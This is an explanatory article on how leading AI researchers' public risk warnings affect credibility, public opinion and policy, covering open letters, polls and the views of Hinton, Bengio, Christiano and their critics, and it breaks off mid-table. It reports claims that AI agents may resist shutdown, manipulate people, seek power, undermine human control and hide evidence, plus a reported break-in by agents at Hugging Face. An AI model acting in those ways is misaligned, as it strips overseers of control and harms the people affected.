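# How prominent scientists' public risk statements shape trust and policy on advanced AI

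## What counts as a scientist's risk statement, and how could it change trust or policy?

A risk statement is a scientist's public claim that something may cause serious harm, with or without a call for action. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have long made such claims, and over roughly the past decade some leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made them about the technology they helped invent. Social scientists study whether these claims change what audiences think of the speaker, and whether public opinion or law changes afterwards. Most of their experiments concern climate change and public health, so the results may not apply fully to AI.

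One of the best-known examples is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

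The organisers of the 22-word statement had fairly modest aims. They wanted to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge, meaning that people who took the danger seriously would learn how many others did too. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that many people in the field voiced such worries only in private. A statement could achieve those aims without changing public opinion, and even a change in public opinion might not lead to a change in the law.

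It is hard to tell which of these happened, because other events in the spring of 2023 could also have shifted opinion or policy that summer. Roose mentions a March letter in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers asked for a six-month pause on the largest AI models. In May, Hinton left Google to speak more freely, the three chief executives met President Biden, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government should intervene.

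### Findings, estimates, advocacy and activism

"Speaking out" covers four acts that people often confuse. One is reporting a finding that others can check, such as how much a city cools when residents replace garden tiles with plants.

Estimating a risk goes further, because the event has not happened and the number rests on judgement. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher numbers, and a journalist could fairly report either figure as the researchers' average.

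Advocacy means publicly backing a policy or course of action through ordinary channels such as interviews, letters and testimony. Activism means direct public action for a cause, such as protest or civil disobedience. A researcher who testifies in favour of licences for AI companies is an advocate, while one who blocks the entrance to a company's office is an activist, even if both want the same law.

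The May 2023 sentence is hard to place among these. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts on the subject treat telling people what they "should" do as a key mark of advocacy. The May 2023 sentence contains a "should" but names no policy. Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers left proposals out on purpose, because a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" and the signatories might disagree about remedies. The sentence is probably best read as a risk statement with a small element of advocacy, so evidence about scientists who push for a particular law may not apply to it.

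A second way of sorting these acts looks at the scientist's relation to the person who has to decide. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, describes four idealised roles:

- The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy altogether.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision maker, without saying what to do.
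- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome.
- The honest broker sets out the available options, and sometimes adds new ones, so that others can choose.

Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a preferred policy as if it followed from the science alone. In a later essay series of the same title, he adds that individuals struggle to act as arbiters or honest brokers on contested issues, and that committees do both jobs better. Other scholars dispute which role scientists should take. Pielke also counts support for a "direction of travel" as advocacy, which would put the signatories of the extinction statement among the issue advocates. They were not answering a committee's question and did not offer a range of options.

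### From a statement to a rule

A warning can also lead to a rule by a longer route, through public opinion. Journalists report the warning, readers come to believe it, they give the issue higher priority, they press politicians to act, and politicians write a rule. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Getting press attention is the easiest step for famous scientists, but coverage may report disagreement about the danger as well as the danger itself. Roose reported that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed, and that sceptics thought the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat.

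The next possible effect is on what people believe, and it is easy to overrate. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, showed it to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the adult population agreed with it. This doesn't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked the same question in May, and respondents could agree on the spot without ever having heard of the statement. Agreement was also shallow, since an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI at most "a little bit" in daily life. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to carry it out.

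Risk statements most often fail to change policy because AI has low salience, meaning it ranks low among the issues people care about or vote on. AI Impacts, a research group that collected surveys in September 2023, reported that most people agreed with the extinction statement but fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

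This is partly because warnings about extinction compete with other concerns, including everyday ones such as the cost of groceries. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who rejected the statement said other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. In the November 2026 US midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

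Political demand requires voters or organised groups to press for action, and politicians to expect consequences if they ignore them. Favourable poll answers are common but aren't enough on their own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

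Evidence of electoral pressure over AI is harder to find. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of the senior congressional staff polled put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to midterm voters, while 93% put inflation and the cost of living there. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who want stricter AI rules have no obvious way to vote for them if they cannot tell which party would deliver them.

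The last step is policy uptake, or officials' use of a warning, which ranges from a mention in debate to an enforced rule. The extinction statement reached the low end of that range almost at once. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The day after the statement's release, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government's approach as "light touch". One day is far too short a time for a new rule, but this kind of attention takes a government little effort and can last for years without producing one.

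The direct route to policy does not depend on public opinion. Officials consult the speaker, or the speaker seeks them out, and the advice informs a decision. On 24 May 2023, for example, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

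This route can fail in other ways. A small circle of individual science advisers once had real influence, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, but governments now have more technical staff and hear from far more people, so one scientist's advice gets lost. Officials may also listen but settle for something weaker than a rule, and the May meeting dwelt on voluntary measures. All three guests ran companies that any rule would bind, so officials have reason to discount what they say, and everyone else has reason to worry if officials take it at face value.

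The two routes reinforce each other. When a prime minister reposts a warning, newspapers have a reason to write about it, and a minister who sees the polls may be more willing to take a scientist's call.

### Trust in whom?

Credibility is how competent, honest and unbiased an audience judges a speaker to be. Trust is the willingness to rely on a speaker, field or institution without personally checking their claims. The two usually go together, but a listener can find a scientist fully credible and still want a second opinion before giving up something valuable.

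A risk statement can also change trust in different people and institutions in different ways. For example, a listener who hears that Hinton left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI may think better of him but worse of his field, since one of its pioneers now calls its product dangerous. Her opinion of science in general, including medicine and weather forecasting, may not change. Her opinion of regulators may fall if she concludes that they knew of the danger and did nothing. Nearly all of these differences would be lost in a survey that measured only whether she "trusts scientists".

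Americans who are pessimistic about AI are more likely to be dissatisfied with how the government regulates it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83% among people who expect AI's impact to be very negative and 43% among those who expect it to be very positive. These figures can't show that scientists' warnings caused the pessimism or the dissatisfaction, and a person may want more regulation while still trusting the regulators.

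### Reading the evidence

Researchers have three main ways to study the effects of a risk statement. The cleanest is the vignette experiment, in which they randomly assign people different versions of a short text and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the texts.

In an experiment, van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 Dutch adults a short article by an invented professor about garden tiles. About half read a neutral version. The others read one in which the professor also told them to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Everyone then rated him from one to seven on nine traits, three each for competence (such as expertise), integrity (such as honesty) and goodwill (such as care about society). His credibility score was the average of the nine ratings.

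To judge whether a difference in such scores is large, researchers compute an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers (the standard deviation). Suppose that the advocate scores 5.3, the neutral author scores 5.1 and the spread is 0.9. These numbers are close to the Dutch ones, where the averages for different versions of the article lay between 5.1 and 5.3. Then

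*d* = (5.3 − 5.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that a random reader of the advocate's text would give the author a higher rating than a random reader of the neutral text would in about 56% of pairings, where 50% would mean no difference. Statistical significance instead measures how surprising a gap would be if the texts had no effect, and with enough respondents even a trivial gap becomes significant.

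Random assignment doesn't show which feature of the text mattered, because the advocate's version was also more personal and more informal, and the experiment tests these differences together. Van Sebille and colleagues list other limits: readers saw one article once, nobody followed up with them, and the ratings of one professor could not be tied to trust in scientists generally. Garden tiles are also a much less divisive topic than AI, and readers may already have an opinion of a famous AI researcher. The result is a reason to doubt that advocacy always reduces a scientist's credibility, but it is little guide to what happens when Hinton calls for a law.

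Repeated polls are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. Pollsters ask new samples of the public the same question over months or years, which can reveal real changes in opinion but not their causes. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 and stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. Scientists' warnings might explain this pattern, but so might party politics or people's own experience of chatbots.

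Polls taken closer together leave less time for other causes to shift opinion, but they often show very little change. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in April 2023, before the extinction statement, and again in June. The share who worried at most a little fell from 71% to 68%. A random June respondent was more worried than a random April one in 52% of pairings, a *d* of about 0.07.

The question's wording also has to stay the same. In April, Rethink Priorities offered verbal categories and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 15%. The change of format could account for most of the difference, so comparing the two results doesn't show that the statement changed public opinion.

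Surveying the same people before and after an event provides only limited evidence of how it changes opinion. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after a talk on extinction risk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data fit a real upward shift thousands of times better than chance, and there is little reason to doubt that answers moved. But the attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group who heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the argument they had just heard. How the wider public would respond to the same argument remains unknown.

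Case histories are the third kind of evidence, and for policy they are often the only kind, since nobody can randomly assign warnings to governments. Historians put documents in chronological order and look for signs of influence, such as a draft that changed after a consultation or a minister who reversed position and gave the warning as the reason. Dates alone can rule out some explanations. Sunak discussed existential threats with three future signatories of the extinction statement six days before its release, so the statement did not introduce him to the idea, though it may have made it a higher priority for him. The method is biased toward famous warnings, because those are the ones historians study and because warnings that officials ignored tend to leave few documents.

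## What have leading AI researchers warned, and how have their views changed?

The first widely signed open letter about AI risk was mild enough for almost anyone in the field to sign. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, released it in January 2015. The signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems do what people want them to do, but they gave no probability of disaster and proposed no limits on anyone's work. They included Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later disagreed sharply about AI risk, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

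FLI asked for far more in March 2023. In its pause letter, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It wanted the labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. Bengio, Musk and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed the letter, but Hinton and LeCun did not.

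The extinction statement of May 2023 contained no such demand, which probably made it easier for the heads of the leading labs to sign. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also includes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, the US congressman Ted Lieu, professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote a letter asking employers not to forbid criticism about risk. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

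Two appeals in autumn 2025 called for binding limits on AI. In September more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use AI for. In October FLI released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories call for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. They did not specify who would judge whether those conditions are met. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

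The largest warning from inside the companies came on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

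The 2026 appeal had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. At least five signatories had also signed the extinction statement. Two of them, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, signed that statement in 2023 as Berkeley professors and the appeal in 2026 as vice presidents at Meta and Google. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the appeal's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

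The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Some of the personal comments beneath the letter go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

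The letters did not become steadily more demanding over the decade. The employees who signed the 2026 letter asked for less than FLI had in 2023 or 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed neither the 2023 pause letter nor the 2025 call for a prohibition. The 2026 letter added the testimony of people who build the systems, many of whom had more to lose by signing than a retired professor would.

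### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims about his colleagues' beliefs.

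Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not dismiss it as fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

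Within a day, two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising highly capable models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements and noted that outsiders had no way to validate them.

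On Wednesday 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In the announcement, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

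The same day, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about the claim of a greater than 10% chance within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. Hinton was accepting someone else's figure as reasonable, which is a weaker claim than making his own forecast. Some outlets misreported the details within hours. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes him correctly but describes him as endorsing a probability of "over" 10%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon.

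### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was at first reluctant to give any number. In a CBS interview in March 2023, while he still worked at Google, a journalist asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed and said between 0 and 100%, then settled on "it's not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He left Google that May, partly to lobby for safeguards, as Fortune (2023) reported. In October he predicted on *60 Minutes* that AI systems might rewrite their own code. He thought people would struggle to switch such systems off because they would be so good at manipulating people.

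In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10%. In late 2024, a few months after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told the BBC there was a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. In spring 2025 he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Fortune reported that he also accused the big companies of lobbying for less regulation and wanted the public to press governments to act.

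Hinton's most hopeful turn came in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports that, at a conference in Las Vegas, he repeated the range of 10% to 20% and argued that attempts to keep people "dominant" over smarter machines would fail. But he also suggested that people could survive without being in charge if developers gave AI a "maternal instinct", because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling this "a better model" for superintelligent AI. The proposal is a direction for research, and he did not explain how to build such an instinct.

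By September 2026, he had mainly changed his estimate of when the danger would arrive. He told the BBC that he had once expected it in 30 to 50 years and later in 10 to 20, but now thought it might be 10 or fewer. He still had some hope because he thought every country had an interest in preventing AI from replacing people and so should eventually cooperate, but he was unsure whether they would do so in time. After briefing US senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures.

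Hinton explained the danger in an interview with *The Atlantic* later that month. When developers give an AI system a goal, the system works out intermediate goals of its own, such as staying switched on or taking control from people who slow it down. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts his example of a system asked to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own sake, but it might still take control because that is an effective way to get things done. Hinton wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models. He compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, a more moderate position than the call for prohibition he had signed a year earlier.

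Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's percentage was not based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. In October, Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that the number was not a prediction. He had used it to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and he noted that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports the exchange. Hinton concedes part of Huang's point, since he presents the figure as an expression of concern rather than a calculation, but he does not concede that the risk is small.

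Hinton was no less worried by late November, when he told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming and that companies were creating "alien beings". He was pleased, though, that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio began speaking publicly about AI risk at about the same time as Hinton but put more effort into remedies. He signed both 2023 statements, and that May he told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades.

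In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build a safer kind of AI. Most companies are developing agents, which are programs that pursue goals by taking actions on their own. He proposed a system without goals, called Scientist AI, that would only explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could use it to estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance were too high. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that this research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

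His tone was darker by September. On the 15th, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that the world needed guardrails like those for nuclear weapons. He pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) shows that he also worried about harms short of extinction. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme", but said an attack that shut down a banking system would still be very serious. He wanted institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and thought society needed time to create them.

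Bengio's optimism in January is compatible with his alarm in September, because he can believe that a technical solution exists and still doubt that companies will wait for it. Even in the AFP interview, he thought people could steer the world towards "democratic values and values of power sharing". The next day, Canada and Germany announced 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, which gives him far more money to test his idea.

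### Paul Christiano

For years Christiano was best known among AI safety researchers for expecting gradual change. In a 2018 essay he made this view precise by predicting that world economic output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in history, so his "slow" scenario was still very fast. But governments and researchers would have several years of obvious upheaval in which to respond.

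He was already very worried about AI in 2023, and the main change by 2026 was in how soon he expected the danger. In spring 2023 he told a podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level (Fortune, 2023). In a blog post that April, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) therefore oversimplifies his earlier view when it says that he had long believed AI would not only develop fairly gradually but also "be made safe".

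Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sets out his reasoning:

1. AI may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it could have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Each improvement then produces more and better automated researchers, who find further improvements. If this loop outruns diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so.
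3. Developers train agents to obtain as much reward as possible. This can teach agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence, and he thinks recent incidents show that the problem is not just theoretical.
4. If developers build superintelligence before they solve this problem, people permanently lose control of it, and "most people could die".

The second step is the weakest, as he more or less acknowledges when he calls the existing evidence "very uncertain". If research runs into shortages that automated researchers cannot fix, the slower path he described in 2018 becomes plausible again.

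Paul Christiano's warnings grew sharper in November. On the 10th, he told an audience in Toronto that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence arriving within a year unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

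He also asked labs to stop improving their training algorithms for now, arguing that their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a lab later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He estimated that better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared his view. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), one reason for his alarm was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

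### What the percentages measure

News reports often place these estimates side by side, although they cover different outcomes and periods. For example, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes in full the estimate of "maybe 20 percent" that Christiano gave in Toronto. That estimate includes cases where people's normal lives end because of collateral damage, so it should be higher than an estimate for takeover alone.

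| Speaker and date | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, late 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | Madhyamam |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% | Axios |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" | The News International |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | Christiano |
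| Hinton, October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10% to 20% | 凤凰网 |
| Christiano, 10 November 2026 | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | Maybe 20% | Wilkins |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like" 10% than 1% | Patel |

A shorter period can turn a similar percentage into a much stronger warning. If the risk is the same every year, the annual risk *h* follows from the total risk *p* over *T* years:

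*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

The middle of Hinton's 2024 range, 15% over 30 years, is about 0.5% a year. The 10% over ten years that he accepted in September 2026 is about 1% a year, roughly double, even though the total is lower. He was speaking loosely both times, and by October he was again talking about "decades", so the comparison is better evidence of how much the time period matters than of a change in his beliefs.

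Christiano's apparent jump from 4% to 10% in ten weeks may also be smaller than it looks. His November remark is consistent with his September estimate, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms: 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. He had described the earlier numbers as subjective beliefs that showed roughly how big he thought the problem was, and had denied having a model that could produce precise or stable ones.

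### Researchers who disagree

LeCun has consistently rejected warnings of extinction. In June 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he dismissed them even more bluntly in *The Wall Street Journal*. He argues that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and a real ability to plan, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and engineers will make advanced AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

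The mathematical results that alarmed Christiano are evidence against LeCun's low opinion of today's systems, though success in mathematics does not show whether they understand the physical world. LeCun and Hinton are closer on remedies than on risk. When Hinton proposed a maternal instinct in 2025, LeCun replied that he had argued for something similar for years. He wants AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails such as "submission to humans" and empathy. They disagree about whether engineers can make such guardrails reliable. Hinton expects a capable system to derive dangerous goals from harmless ones, but LeCun expects its designers to prevent this.

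Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI to set policy. They considered three possible grounds for a probability: how often similar events happened in the past, a tested theory of how the event comes about, and personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no agreed theory, so the estimates rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor called them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Hinton and Christiano largely agree that the estimates rest on judgement, since both say they cannot calculate the risk, but they think a danger can justify action before anyone can measure it.

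Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people, companies and laws adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They wanted governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they opposed policies that would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They disagreed with Christiano mainly about what sets the pace of change. In his scenario, research inside a few data centres speeds up until nobody outside can respond, while Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the outside world limits how much power any AI system can gain.

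Other researchers object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the pause letter within days. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that make developers disclose their training data and label AI-generated content, and that hold companies responsible for what their products do. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and promises of paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do. The dispute is partly about priorities, and someone could consistently support these laws and sign the extinction statement.

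The computer scientist Cal Newport made a different complaint about the September 2026 warnings in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He was not much surprised by Coxon, because he remembered a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would rapidly improve itself. He was more shocked that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon.

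## Do scientists lose credibility when they call for policies?

Many scientists who study a danger avoid recommending what to do about it, because they expect the public to trust them less if they do. Van Sebille and colleagues describe this worry among climate scientists. AI researchers have reason to share it, because their public requests since 2015 range from more safety research to a ban on superintelligence. The climate scientist Simon Donner has argued that advocacy is a matter of degree, and that the more a statement depends on the speaker's values as well as on evidence, the more the speaker risks alienating people with different values. Researchers have tested statements with different degrees of advocacy, mostly by attributing them to invented climate scientists and showing them to American readers.

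### Calling for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known of these experiments in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the design. A sample of 1,235 American adults read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson. Some learned that he was a climate scientist, and others that he led the weather team at a local TV station. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview he had given:

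1. He reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million.
2. He added information about the risks and effects of climate change.
3. He discussed the pros and cons of two policies.
4. He urged people to act on climate change but named no policy.
5. He called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants.
6. He called for more nuclear power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants, and the loss was slight, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. He didn't lose it for being specific, because another post asked just as specifically for "strict limits on carbon emissions from coal power plants", as Skeptical Science quotes it, without losing him credibility.

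Kotcher and colleagues offered two explanations. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants in 2014, so readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to build them. The other explanation, quoted by IFLScience, is that readers who wrongly thought nuclear power was a major cause of climate change would conclude that he had got the science wrong. The experiment cannot show whether readers doubted his honesty or his competence.

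The evidence that the other posts did no harm is weaker than the headlines suggested. About 206 people read each post, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss a real loss of *d* = 0.2 nearly half the time. Readers also saw only a short post, not the interview in which Wilson made his case. One of the researchers pointed out in The Conversation that Wilson, an older white man, fit the stereotype of a scientist, and that women and non-white scientists may have less freedom to advocate. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated.

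Members of the same team then varied the topic and the proposed policy separately. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers. Another added a call for a law that few people would mind, such as one requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings. A third called for a law that people were likely to dispute, such as one requiring yearly flu shots for all Americans.

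The table shows how much each call changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the dangers. The credibility figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixes errors in the original data. An asterisk marks a difference too large to put down to chance.

| Topic | Uncontroversial law | Controversial law | How controversial readers found the second law (1 to 5) |
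|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 3.64 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 | 3.25 |
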